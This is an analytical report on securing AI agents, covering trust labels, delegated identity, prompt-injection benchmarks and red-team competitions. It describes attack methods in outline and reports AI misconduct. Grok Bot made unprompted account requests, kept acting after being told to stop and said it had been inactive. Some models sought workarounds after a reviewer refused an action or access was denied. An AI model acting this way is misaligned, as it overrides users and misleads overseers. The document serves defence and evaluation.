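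SPA saves the invoice with its original label. On Tuesday the planner sees only a description of what the agent saved, not the account number, and writes a complete plan. The software checks the whole plan before any tool runs and rejects it if low-trust data would reach an action that needs higher trust. It does not send the plan back for another attempt, because repeated rejections could help an attacker find a version that passes.

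With these checks, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with several linked requests. But the checks also reduced task completion. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 29.0% of tasks with the checks and 53.0% without them. On the linked tasks, it completed 35.3% with them and 62.5% without. Most of the drop came from plans that used low-trust tool results in more sensitive actions, as many legitimate tasks do.

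SPA addresses the kind of false memory that Zhang and colleagues planted by email. An agent could still save the attacker's text, but the text would keep its low-trust label and could not later direct a payment. The protection disappears if the software loses the label when it stores the text.

### When the labels or policies are wrong

A wrong label can make the software allow an attack or block ordinary work. In Ji and colleagues' tests, SEAgent wrongly stopped two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would allow both tasks. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so that label would also give outsiders a way to influence those actions.

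It can be just as hard to establish who is allowed to read a piece of data. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared the message more widely. Correct policies can also be hard to establish. CaMeL's policies can express detailed rules about where a tool's inputs must come from, but Girrens and Wang point out that security then depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly.

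The software can also assign labels incorrectly. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that Garby and two colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sends a file to Priya if an email contains a certain word and to Tom otherwise. Both names come from the trusted plan, but the email determines which one the program uses. The interpreter can miss that influence and still label the chosen name as trusted. The version by Peters-Gill and colleagues inherits the flaw, and they list a fix as future work.

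Designers have suggested several ways to improve labels. Mail servers can already authenticate some senders' addresses, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes higher trust for signed documents from known sources. A signature confirms who sent an invoice, but not that the account number is correct. Costa and colleagues also suggest raising a document's trust level after it passes a prompt injection detector. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, because an attack that fools the detector would then be labeled trusted.

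In the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues describe, ordinary code checks the policy before each tool call. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) contradicts this description, arguing that FIDES relies on the language model to enforce its policies and that an attacker can confuse the model. The newer paper's own design also enforces its rules in code. It divides recipients into trusted, untrusted and unknown, and sends messages for unknown recipients to a separate checker. The checker receives all the records that may have influenced the message, which can help it spot a paraphrase or a coded reference.

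### Correct labels on false information

A label records where information came from, not whether it is true. For example, a customer's email could lead CaMeL's second model to leave a complaint out of the summary for Priya. The summary would be labeled low-trust, but an employee reading a fluent paragraph might not notice that anything was missing.

Costa and colleagues reply that a stricter policy can require both the contents of a message and the decision to send it to have high trust. That would block the misleading summary, but also every accurate summary of outside mail. A company might accept this for payment instructions but not for everyday correspondence, where it could instead show Priya the source and a link to the original message.

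The planner can also make a poor decision without breaking a rule. In one banking task, FIDES was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the hidden description. The policy allowed the change because the amount and date had high trust.

An agent's choice of actions can also leak private information. If Dana's agent cancels a work meeting whenever a hospital writes to her, her colleagues may guess something about her health even though no message contains private text. FIDES tracks the data that an action carries, but not what an observer might infer from the sequence of actions. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because full protection would prevent the agent from using almost any tool with visible effects after it had read something private.

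### When safe labels block useful work

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for when each piece of data has so many labels that they no longer distinguish anything. Dana's agent might reach that point after a morning of reading both her inboxes. Its working text would then be labeled as having low trust and few permitted readers, so almost any further action would need an exception.

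Designers often reply that better models will reduce the loss, and the results partly support them. About three-quarters of the failures that Kim and colleagues analysed came from models mishandling untrusted data, most often by using placeholders incorrectly. A model with more practice could avoid many of those mistakes. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, and the loss from using CaMeL is smaller for the strongest current models than for weaker ones.

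A better model can't help when the task itself breaks the policy. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of them, as intended. Dana's invoice payment is the same kind of task, because the account number comes from an email however well the planner interprets the request. The practical remedy is for the agent to take the account number from a trusted source, such as the confirmed supplier record, and the less sensitive details from the invoice.

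Researchers have also looked for less restrictive ways to use labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much a source influenced a result, so that a trace of low-trust data can count less than a copied paragraph, though such estimates would make the checks less certain. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the model that reads untrusted data use tools, which CaMeL forbids, but restricts those tools once the model has read such data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey published in March 2026, still lists principled rules for relaxing labels and more efficient ways to track data among the open problems.

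When an agent has access to both personal and company accounts, someone also has to decide who sets the labels. Girrens and Wang assume that a trusted deployer configures the labels and policies. Dana could decide who may read her bank balance, and her employer could do the same for its customer records. But if her personal agent sends the company's payment system an account number with a high-trust label, the employer has to trust the software that attached the label.

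## The case for managing the agent's identity and authority

An employer can decide whether to trust the software behind a payment request only if its payment system can identify that software. When an agent signs in as an employee, the system cannot distinguish between the two. It gives the agent all the employee's permissions, logs the agent's actions under the employee's name, and cannot block the agent without also blocking the employee. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* raises this concern about Grok Bot, which may inherit its user's access to customer records, email and internal applications.

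Supporters of delegation want an agent to have its own identity, act for a named person and receive short-lived permission for a stated task. Companies already do much the same for visiting auditors, who get a badge with their own name, their host's name and an expiry date instead of borrowing an employee's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for company security chiefs, applies this idea to agents. OpenAI sells agents to these companies and benefits if they deploy more of them, but most of the guide's advice extends methods that companies have long used for staff and servers.

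### One task from request to revocation

Suppose Dana asks the agent her employer provides to correct one customer's phone number. Under the design in OpenAI's guide, with some details filled in from common practice, delegation would work like this:

1. Dana signs in through the company's usual login page and gives the agent the task. The agent's runtime proves its own identity with a separate credential, so it never needs her password.
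2. The company's authorization server, which issues tokens, checks for consent. An administrator has already approved the systems this agent may use, and Dana's request supplies consent for this job. A more sensitive job might also need her manager's approval.
3. The server issues a task token that records Dana, the agent, the purpose, the limits and an expiry time. The agent's software exchanges it for a narrower token that works only at the customer database, only for this record and only for ten minutes.
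4. The database checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, whether it names this database, and whether it covers the proposed edit. It then makes the change and logs it as the agent's work for Dana.
5. The permission ends when the token expires. Dana or the security team can also cancel it earlier.

An attacker who steals the database token can reach one customer's record for at most ten minutes. The task token is more valuable because software can exchange it for other tokens, so it should stay in a credential store that the model cannot read.

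Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. The server can prevent this by tying a token to a secret key in the agent's runtime and requiring the runtime to sign every request with that key. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature. The protection fails if the attacker controls the runtime, because the runtime will sign the attacker's requests.

Cancelling a task takes more than one action. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a working token at another service, while revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. If a database checks only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, Dana's ten-minute token could remain usable for up to ten minutes after cancellation. The database could instead check every token with the authorization server. Cancellation would then take effect at once, but each request would take longer, and work would stop whenever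 the server was down. Neither method restores an old phone number or recalls a file the agent has already sent.

### The overlap rule

Delegation limits the agent to actions that its user, its own permissions and the current task all allow:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's grant

Suppose the same agent also helps the payroll team, so it can open the salary folder, which Dana cannot. While it corrects the phone number, the rule gives these results:

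| Proposed action | Dana's rights | Agent's rights | Task's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change this customer's phone number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change another customer's record | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Approve a supplier payment | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Open the salary folder | No | Yes | No | Blocked |

If Dana asked for a colleague's salary, the task's grant might include the folder, but the request would still fail because she doesn't have access to it. Hardy's compiler lacked this protection because the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, not the customer's. By contrast, when an agent uses Dana's login, the service checks only her rights, so a malicious email could lead the agent to approve payments with her authority.

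Some of these controls already exist. When an app acts for a signed-in employee in Microsoft 365, it can do only what both its own grant and the employee's rights allow. But there is usually no grant specific to the task. A typical OAuth permission covers a whole category, such as reading all of a user's mail, and can last for months. A newer OAuth extension lets an app request permission for a single payment, specifying the amount and payee, but it works only at services that support it. Elsewhere, a company would need a gateway in front of the service to check each request against the task.

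When an agent passes part of a job to another agent, each new token should carry the same limits or tighter ones. The rule makes this easy to arrange, because overlapping the permissions with another set can never add to them. The internet standard for exchanging tokens, published in 2020, allows a token to record the whole chain of agents. But under the standard, the receiving service should base its decision on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents only as background information. In the demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent emailed job applicants' details to an outsider after another agent passed it a tainted request. A token that listed both agents would have helped investigators afterwards, but a service that followed the standard could not have used the earlier agent as grounds for refusing the email.

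A task that spans Dana's personal and company accounts needs permission from two owners. If she wants an agent to find a train receipt in her private mail and attach it to an expense claim, she can grant access to the mail, but only her employer can grant access to the expense system. The agent would hold two tokens from two servers, and each service would check its own. Neither check covers data moving between the services, so the agent could copy a private letter into the claim along with the receipt even if both tokens were valid. Delegation therefore limits which services the agent can access, but labels or a narrow channel must still limit what it moves between them.

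### Three frameworks and one large payment

OpenAI's guide can be compared with two other frameworks from the summer of 2026 using the example of a payment. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the instruction until the right people have approved it.

OpenAI would have the payment system enforce the threshold, because a control works best close to the effect it limits. The guide also suggests measuring the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. This is often much smaller than what the agent can reach. An agent connected to a company's main bank account can reach all the money in it, but if every payment over $1,000 needs approval, the agent can't send more than $1,000 in a single payment without it. The company would also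 need a limit on the daily total, or the agent could send $999 many times.

*CAGE-1*, an independent technical report, presents a method for deciding whether an agent is ready to deploy. The method scores the agent on 12 dimensions, including identity and authority, memory, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. A central term is "standing", the authority that a person, an agent or an approval chain holds at a particular time. Suppose a manager approves the $75,000 payment on Monday and moves to another department on Tuesday. If the agent sends the payment on Wednesday, its token may describe authority that the manager no longer has. *CAGE-1* would require the system to check standing just before the payment takes effect, and to hold, narrow, refuse or escalate the payment if the check fails.

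Sure also distinguishes evidence from control. A log can prove that the agent sent $75,000 without approval, but it cannot bring the money back. An evaluator should look for a record that the system checked authority and policy before the payment, then replay the case under changed conditions. The system should allow a payment it had refused once the right manager approves it, and refuse it again if that manager loses the authority to approve. This test is more demanding than asking whether the company has an approval policy, and a company could run it with invented payments.

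Both frameworks mainly concern agents that the employer controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, ask what changes when the supplier has an agent too. Their report, which Australia's industry department commissioned, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
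- Under federated governance, several organisations share a platform and agree on its rules, but none can control the others' agents.
- In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

If the supplier's agent sends a false invoice, the employer can stop its own agent from paying, but it cannot inspect the supplier's agent or cancel that agent's credentials. On a shared platform, the operator might suspend the supplier's agent under the agreed rules. On the open internet, the employer may have only its own defences and whatever public systems exist for identifying agents. Reid and colleagues write that such controls depend on infrastructure that is missing, including agent identity standards.

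The three frameworks fit together fairly well. OpenAI's guide covers how to issue and enforce permissions, *CAGE-1* covers how to test them, and the Australian report covers where an employer's control ends. Dana's personal agent is harder to fit into these frameworks because her employer did not deploy it, and if company policy forbids it, its vendor and her employer have no agreement. Reid and colleagues also exclude failures caused by a person breaking the agreed rules, as an employee does by connecting a forbidden agent.

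### Standards still in progress

Employers cannot yet buy a product that follows a finished standard for agent identity. OpenAI's guide points to several related efforts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long had guidance on "zero trust", the principle that a request should not be trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also run an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the centre has published an analysis of responses it received about agent security.

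For internet protocols, the guide cites *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal by Kasselman and colleagues. By August it had reached at least its fourth version but was still an individual draft. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and submission does not imply endorsement. Companies can build most of the steps in Dana's example from existing OAuth standards, but they lack a common way for one company's systems to understand another's description of an agent and its task.

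### Agents that the employer does not own

An employer can require its own agents to use delegation, but an employee's personal agent uses whatever credentials the employee gives it. If Dana connects Muse to her work account through an OAuth grant, her employer at least sees an entry for the app. If she gives Muse an API key instead, there is no grant, and Columbus points out that controls that monitor only OAuth grants will miss the connection.

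Columbus suggests checking records of newly issued keys, connector activity and the audit log of the service that accepts the key. From these, an employer can learn that someone created a key on Tuesday and that the key was used to read 4,000 records that night, but may not be able to tell whether Muse, a spreadsheet or a thief used it. Muse's separate credential store doesn't help, because the employer still sees only a valid key.

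VentureBeat, where Columbus's article appeared, tested how much an employee could do with Muse without writing code. Seven requests in plain language produced a working app for tracking business deals, which could import data and reject invalid numbers. In a separate test, Muse added a row to a live Google Sheet in nine seconds. The product had no console for company administrators, no way to export audit records to a company's security software, and no link to tools that detect leaks of company data. Meta's launch documents didn't mention any of these features either.

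The test used a personal Google account with no company systems attached, so it could not show whether an employer's controls would have detected or blocked Muse, and it did not show any leak. It is useful because it shows how little skill an employee needs to build an unofficial business tool that holds company data.

Measurements of use at work are scarce. Columbus cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that people downloaded Muse 2.5 million times in its first 13 days, but that total includes people who never used it for work. The Jazz telemetry that Lorica cites is more relevant because it measures the share of companies where Muse touched corporate data. But Jazz is a security company that benefits when employers worry about this, and the companies it can observe may not be typical. Its figures also don't indicate whether employers had approved Muse or how sensitive the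 data was, so they can't show how much harm Muse could do.

### Requests that no one made

An employee can approve an agent's connections and still not know when it uses them. NewCore, a company that sells a gateway between agents and the accounts they use, studied Grok Bot on two employees' laptops. Over five days, the bots made 31 unprompted requests for data in the employees' calendars, mail, Slack and GitHub. Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Ars Technica report, adds that some requests came while a laptop was closed or its owner was asleep.

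According to the same summary, one employee told the bot four times to stop acting on its own initiative. In its quoted reply, the bot said it would not set up the checks and would stop suggesting them, which reads more like a response to a declined offer. Either way, the employee had reason to think no checks would run, and more requests followed. When asked about overnight access, the bot looked twice and said it had been inactive.

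Ido Hoorvitch, the NewCore researcher, attributes the behaviour to the product's design. Grok Bot runs automatic "turns", in which it reviews its context, picks an action and uses connected tools with the user's credentials. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that these turns leave no record in the chat history. Most users would look there, and the missing record may help explain the wrong answer.

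The bot does warn users during setup, with a short message that it keeps working while they are away and interacts with connected apps. NewCore objects that the message scrolls off the screen quickly, does not require explicit consent and does not make clear that the bot will start using those apps without being asked. Grok Bot also asks permission before changing anything in an app, so the requests were less dangerous than unapproved payments or edits would have been. Reading an inbox still exposes the agent to anything strangers have sent there.

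NewCore told Grok Bot's support team about the problem on 4 November. Eight days later, an update added a "proactive messages" setting that team administrators can use to turn off the independent check-ins. The setting is on by default. Ubergizmo reported that the company behind Grok Bot did not respond to requests for comment. An employer whose staff use personal subscriptions may not control the dashboard where the setting appears.

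Observing two employees for five days is not enough to show how often Grok Bot does this elsewhere, and the finding helps NewCore sell its gateway. Still, the case shows what delegation could change. If the bot had its own identity, Slack and GitHub could log its requests under its name, and a security team could notice a burst of them at three in the morning. If every request also required a task token, the bot would have had none, because no one had given it a task.

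A vendor could get around that limit by treating "keep an eye on my accounts" as a permanent task. The permissions of the user, the agent and the task would then all cover nearly everything, so the overlap rule would remove very little. An employer that adopts delegation therefore has to limit how broad a task can be and how long it can last. For example, a daily check of Dana's calendar at eight o'clock could use a token that expires after five minutes and cannot open her mail.

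### Agents in bank accounts

Banks face the same difficulty with their customers. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (23 October 2026) relays an Axios report that major US banks had detected outside agents working in customers' accounts. Madison Mills, the Axios reporter, told CBS that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password. The banks had not vetted these agents, and customers who shared a password with one broke their bank's terms of service.

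An agent that logs in to a customer's bank account presents the correct password and then behaves like software, as does a criminal's program using a stolen password. Blocking every automated session would shut out agents that customers chose to use, but allowing them all would make theft easier. The customer also has no easy way to limit the agent's access, for example by letting it see a balance but not move money.

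Internet companies are developing ways for agents to identify themselves. In *The age of agents*, written for the network company Cloudflare, Lee explains that sorting bots into good and bad no longer works well because individual users, and not only a bot's owner, now direct what it does. In one scheme, Web Bot Auth, the company behind an agent publishes a set of public keys, and the agent signs each request it sends to a website. The site fetches the keys and checks the signature. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* lists a shopping and productivity agent that publishes its keys this way.

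Akamai, which, like Cloudflare, sells bot-management tools, also names Know Your Agent and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as emerging methods. Payment companies also want a common approach. Quanta Bits (2026), a newsletter, reported in August that Visa, Mastercard and 24 other members had formed an alliance to work on identity, authorization and fraud in purchases by agents.

A valid signature could show Dana's bank which company's agent had sent a request, but it would not prove that Dana had sent the agent or wanted it to pay anyone. For that, the bank would also need a grant of permission from Dana that it could check and cancel. Signing is also voluntary. An agent that uses her saved password in an ordinary browser can leave its requests unsigned, and the bank may be unable to tell it from a customer or a thief. Signatures are therefore more useful for admitting agents the bank recognises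 than for detecting other agents.

A bank could make the official route more attractive by letting a signed agent with a customer's grant read balances and make small payments to existing payees, while asking for extra confirmation when an unsigned session appears automated. An employer could similarly let staff register a personal agent that may see only their free and busy times at work. The registered route has to be useful enough that people choose it over sharing a password. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight.

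### The right agent with the wrong action

Even a perfect identity check establishes only who is acting and for whom. OpenAI's guide illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The company already permits payments to that vendor, and the price is within the limit. But renewing would commit the company to a contract, which no one asked the agent to do.

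No attacker is involved, and every credential is genuine. A token for "payments to approved vendors under $500" might allow the renewal, but a token for "pay invoice 4471" would not. The narrower token works even if the agent doesn't recognise that a renewal has legal consequences, because the payment system only has to compare the request with an invoice number.

The same approach can stop the agent from paying a false account number given in a supplier's email, if the grant names the account in the confirmed supplier record. But if the model writes the grant after reading the email, the attacker may be able to influence both the payment and the permission for it. The authorization server should therefore build the grant from Dana's request and the company's own records before the agent opens any outside text.

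Narrow grants suit tasks with a clear end, such as paying an invoice or changing a phone number. "Deal with my inbox" has no clear end, and a grant broad enough to cover it would also allow many things Dana does not want. Grants also protect information less well than they protect money. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can approve each reply before it goes out, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

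Some legitimate tasks also need more access than expected. A customer's record might be locked, or an invoice might refer to a contract in another folder. OpenAI advises that the agent then pause and request a new grant, and that the system never silently widen the old one. The company can settle routine requests with a fixed policy, but a person has to judge whether the others are justified, often from an explanation the agent wrote after reading material that may have misled it.

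## Can the model or the user be relied on to stop a bad action?

Whichever safeguards Dana and her employer choose, some decisions are still left to the model and a few to the user. A gatekeeper that lets Muse edit customer records depends on Muse to edit the right one. When an agent asks for more access, someone has to read its explanation and refuse if the request makes no sense. Researchers and vendors disagree about how far to trust the model or the user. If models almost never obey instructions written by strangers, and users catch the failures, Dana could keep one agent for home and work under fairly light controls.

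### The argument for trusting them

Models have become much harder to mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Dots, which run on that model, received 16,600 malicious emails mixed with about twice as many harmless ones. No malicious email got a Dot to take an unauthorised action, such as disclosing private information, forwarding mail or diverting a payment.

Vendors also run classifiers, models that look for one kind of problem in what an agent reads or is about to do. Claude Code's "auto mode" approves safer actions on the user's behalf and, according to Anthropic, catches about 83% of cases in which the agent is about to overstep its task. The user can still decide on payments, disclosures and other high-privilege actions.

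Several imperfect layers can together provide good protection. Suppose 1% of malicious messages mislead the model, the classifier misses 20% of the resulting actions, and Dana approves half of those that reach her. Then one malicious message in a thousand does harm (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001).

Supporters can add that the alternatives also fail or limit what agents can do. Meta's engineers found ways out of Muse's virtual machine, and label checks left some agents unable to finish half their tasks. People make mistakes too. Anthropic said of its internal test with the stolen credentials that a human contractor with the same script would have done what Claude did. By that standard, an agent only has to be about as hard to fool as the employee who would otherwise read the invoices.

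The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that the layers fail for unrelated reasons. An email that seems to come from a supplier Dana knows may get past the model, the classifier and Dana because it looks plausible at every layer. The real figure could then be much closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

### How AgentDojo measures resistance

Much of the evidence on defences comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives an agent simulated accounts and tools. Each case combines a "user task", which is ordinary work such as paying a bill, with an "injection task", which is what the attacker wants, such as a transfer to another account. Both tasks come from the same setting, such as banking, so a setting with 20 user tasks and five injection tasks can yield 100 cases. The attacker's text appears in material the agent will read during the user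 task, and software then checks what the agent did.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate alongside the share of user tasks completed, because an agent that refused all work would resist every attack. The attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people wrote attacks for AgentDojo cases, and an attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. Automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's task, so an attack that derailed the user's work could count only if it was automated.

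AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer distinguish between the best models, as Peters-Gill and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 showed. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason. A perfect score on such a test shows resistance to known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences it tested.

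### Public competitions and automated attackers

Competitions let people invent attacks that a fixed benchmark lacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large competition, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies, including several not yet public. The agents used simulated tools, and their names were hidden so that participants could not tell whose model they were attacking. Participants could write to an agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read.

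*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition focused on hidden instructions, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer control. Participants had to change what the agent did without the user noticing, and a user can't stop an action they don't notice. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts.

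That average combines strong and weak models and includes many drafts, since participants made an average of 586 attempts each. A criminal would write drafts too, and would need only one that worked. Some attacks work on only some models. The organisers published 95 that succeeded against Qwen, a Chinese family of models, but did not work on any closed-source model. A model's score on a published list therefore depends partly on which models the attacks were written for. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions every quarter to keep the test current.

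Automated attackers can now outperform human ones. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the same competition's arena. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Most criminals probably don't have anything as good as GPT-Red yet, so the 84% figure is a better guide to future attacks than to present ones.

### When an outsider simply asks

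An outsider may not need to plant instructions, because an agent that negotiates for its user has to share some information. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) is a benchmark built around such conversations. An assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar, medical history and financial records talks to a possibly hostile agent from a travel, property or insurance company. The benchmark has 12 invented users and 864 attacks, 611 on privacy and 253 on security.

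In a privacy attack, the company's agent asks for information and gives a plausible reason. The assistant would be wrong to refuse every request, because the company often needs a less detailed version of the information. An insurer may need a rough value for the contents of a home, but not an itemised list. In a security attack, the company's agent tries to get the assistant to act against the user's wishes. About 61% of these attacks push expensive options, 25% disrupt existing arrangements, such as by cancelling appointments, and 15% involve email fraud.

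Gomaa and colleagues tested seven models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the model, privacy attacks succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases and security attacks in 2% to 60%. The more capable models did better at the user's task but leaked more, which suggests that progress in capability alone won't solve the problem. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-5, one of the models tested, also judged the results, which could have skewed the comparison.

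Dana's agent could face the same kind of request. If it asks to move a client call, the client's agent might ask why, and the reason, a dentist appointment, is in her private calendar. A filter that looks for injected instructions would not flag the question. A separate work agent that had received only her free and busy times could not reveal the appointment, even if it tried to answer.

### One attempt and a hundred

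An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a success rate of 1% per attempt, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 10%.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to work than the formula assumes. The overall chance of success can also be lower than the formula predicts. A defender may notice the failed attempts and block the sender, or the 1% may be an average over very different tasks. In the extreme case, an attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the other 99, so 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task would still have only a 1% chance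 of success.

According to Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack attempt in one setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached that level by the eighth. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts.

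Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, did much better. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure is more useful to Dana if an attacker is targeting her specifically, because that attacker will send more than one email.

Attackers can also spread their attempts across many people. An email with a 0.1% success rate sent to 10,000 users will mislead about ten agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Each user's risk is small, but the attacker may not care which agents are misled.

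### Results from late 2026

According to the September card, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks on average, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks hide instructions in outside material. OpenAI also tested the model on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its 2026 competitions. With safeguards on and 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

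Astra failed 0.21% of the time in the first test and 8.5% in the second. The tests used different attacks and different numbers of attempts. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra's result in the first test may partly reflect that training.

Anthropic's figures are lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Claude Opus 5 worked in Anthropic's own software. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. These figures aren't enough to rank Opus 5 above Astra, because each company reported its own results and may have selected different attacks.

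Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But in tests without the commercial products' extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated as an agent. Resisting instructions in a stranger's text and refusing a harmful request from the user are separate abilities, and the model needs the second when an attacker tricks the user into pasting a prompt.

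Resistance can vary within a product family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, scored 97.13% against indirect attacks. Its failure rate of 2.87% is about 14 times Astra's, so an agent that passes routine work to a cheaper model could lose much of its protection. But the most capable model isn't always the safest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. TechRepublic notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

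The tests on Dots are closer to Dana's situation, because a Dot works through incoming mail unprompted. In the test with 16,600 malicious emails, GPT-Red knew the Dot's task, its tools and the rules for when to ask its user. In a second test, GPT-Red refined a single email after each failure, using the Dot's replies and actions as feedback. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 chains, and none succeeded.

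When n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 2,638 independent attempts, that limit would be 0.11%. But the attempts within a chain build on one another, so it is safer to count the 100 chains, which gives a limit of about 3% per chain. That is a strong result for a test of this size, but it doesn't establish that a determined attacker would succeed no more than once in 1,000 tries.

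Human testers found problems in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules and retested some of the scenarios, and the changes worked in those. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, but says that exploiting them typically takes considerable preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

Newer models may also be harder to test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's November card, which reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may be more careful there than in a real inbox. OpenAI also found that both new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules. It responded by making them more cautious about high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are a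 different problem from prompt injection, but the result shows that a new release can be worse at resisting attacks than the one before it.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that people click without reading, though it is often taken that way.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful user refuses nine of the harmful requests, along with 61 others that are unnecessary or unclear. A careless user refuses 70 requests at random, which on average include fewer than one harmful request. Both users approve 93% of requests, so a researcher could tell them apart only by knowing which requests were harmful and how many of those each user refused.

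Anthropic reports that users pay less attention to each approval request the more requests they get, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. In its usage data, experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt it more often while it is working. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

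That may be a sensible way to supervise a programming agent, but the data can't prove it, because experienced users may also give the agent different work. Anthropic warns that the approach demands technical skill and attention. The user also has to be watching, so Dana can't interrupt an agent that reads her mail while she is asleep.

The 93% comes from a tool for developers, who often have to judge technical commands. Dana would find "Pay £4,200 to this account?" easier to understand, but she might still approve it if the account number came from a fraudulent invoice. The request should show her where the number came from. Software outside the model should supply that information, because the invoice may have misled the agent too.

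An agent may also try to get around a refusal. Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands. In one test, OpenAI started each run just after this reviewer had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by trying something similar again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards. Even so, an employer should block the action itself rather than rely on the agent to accept a refusal.

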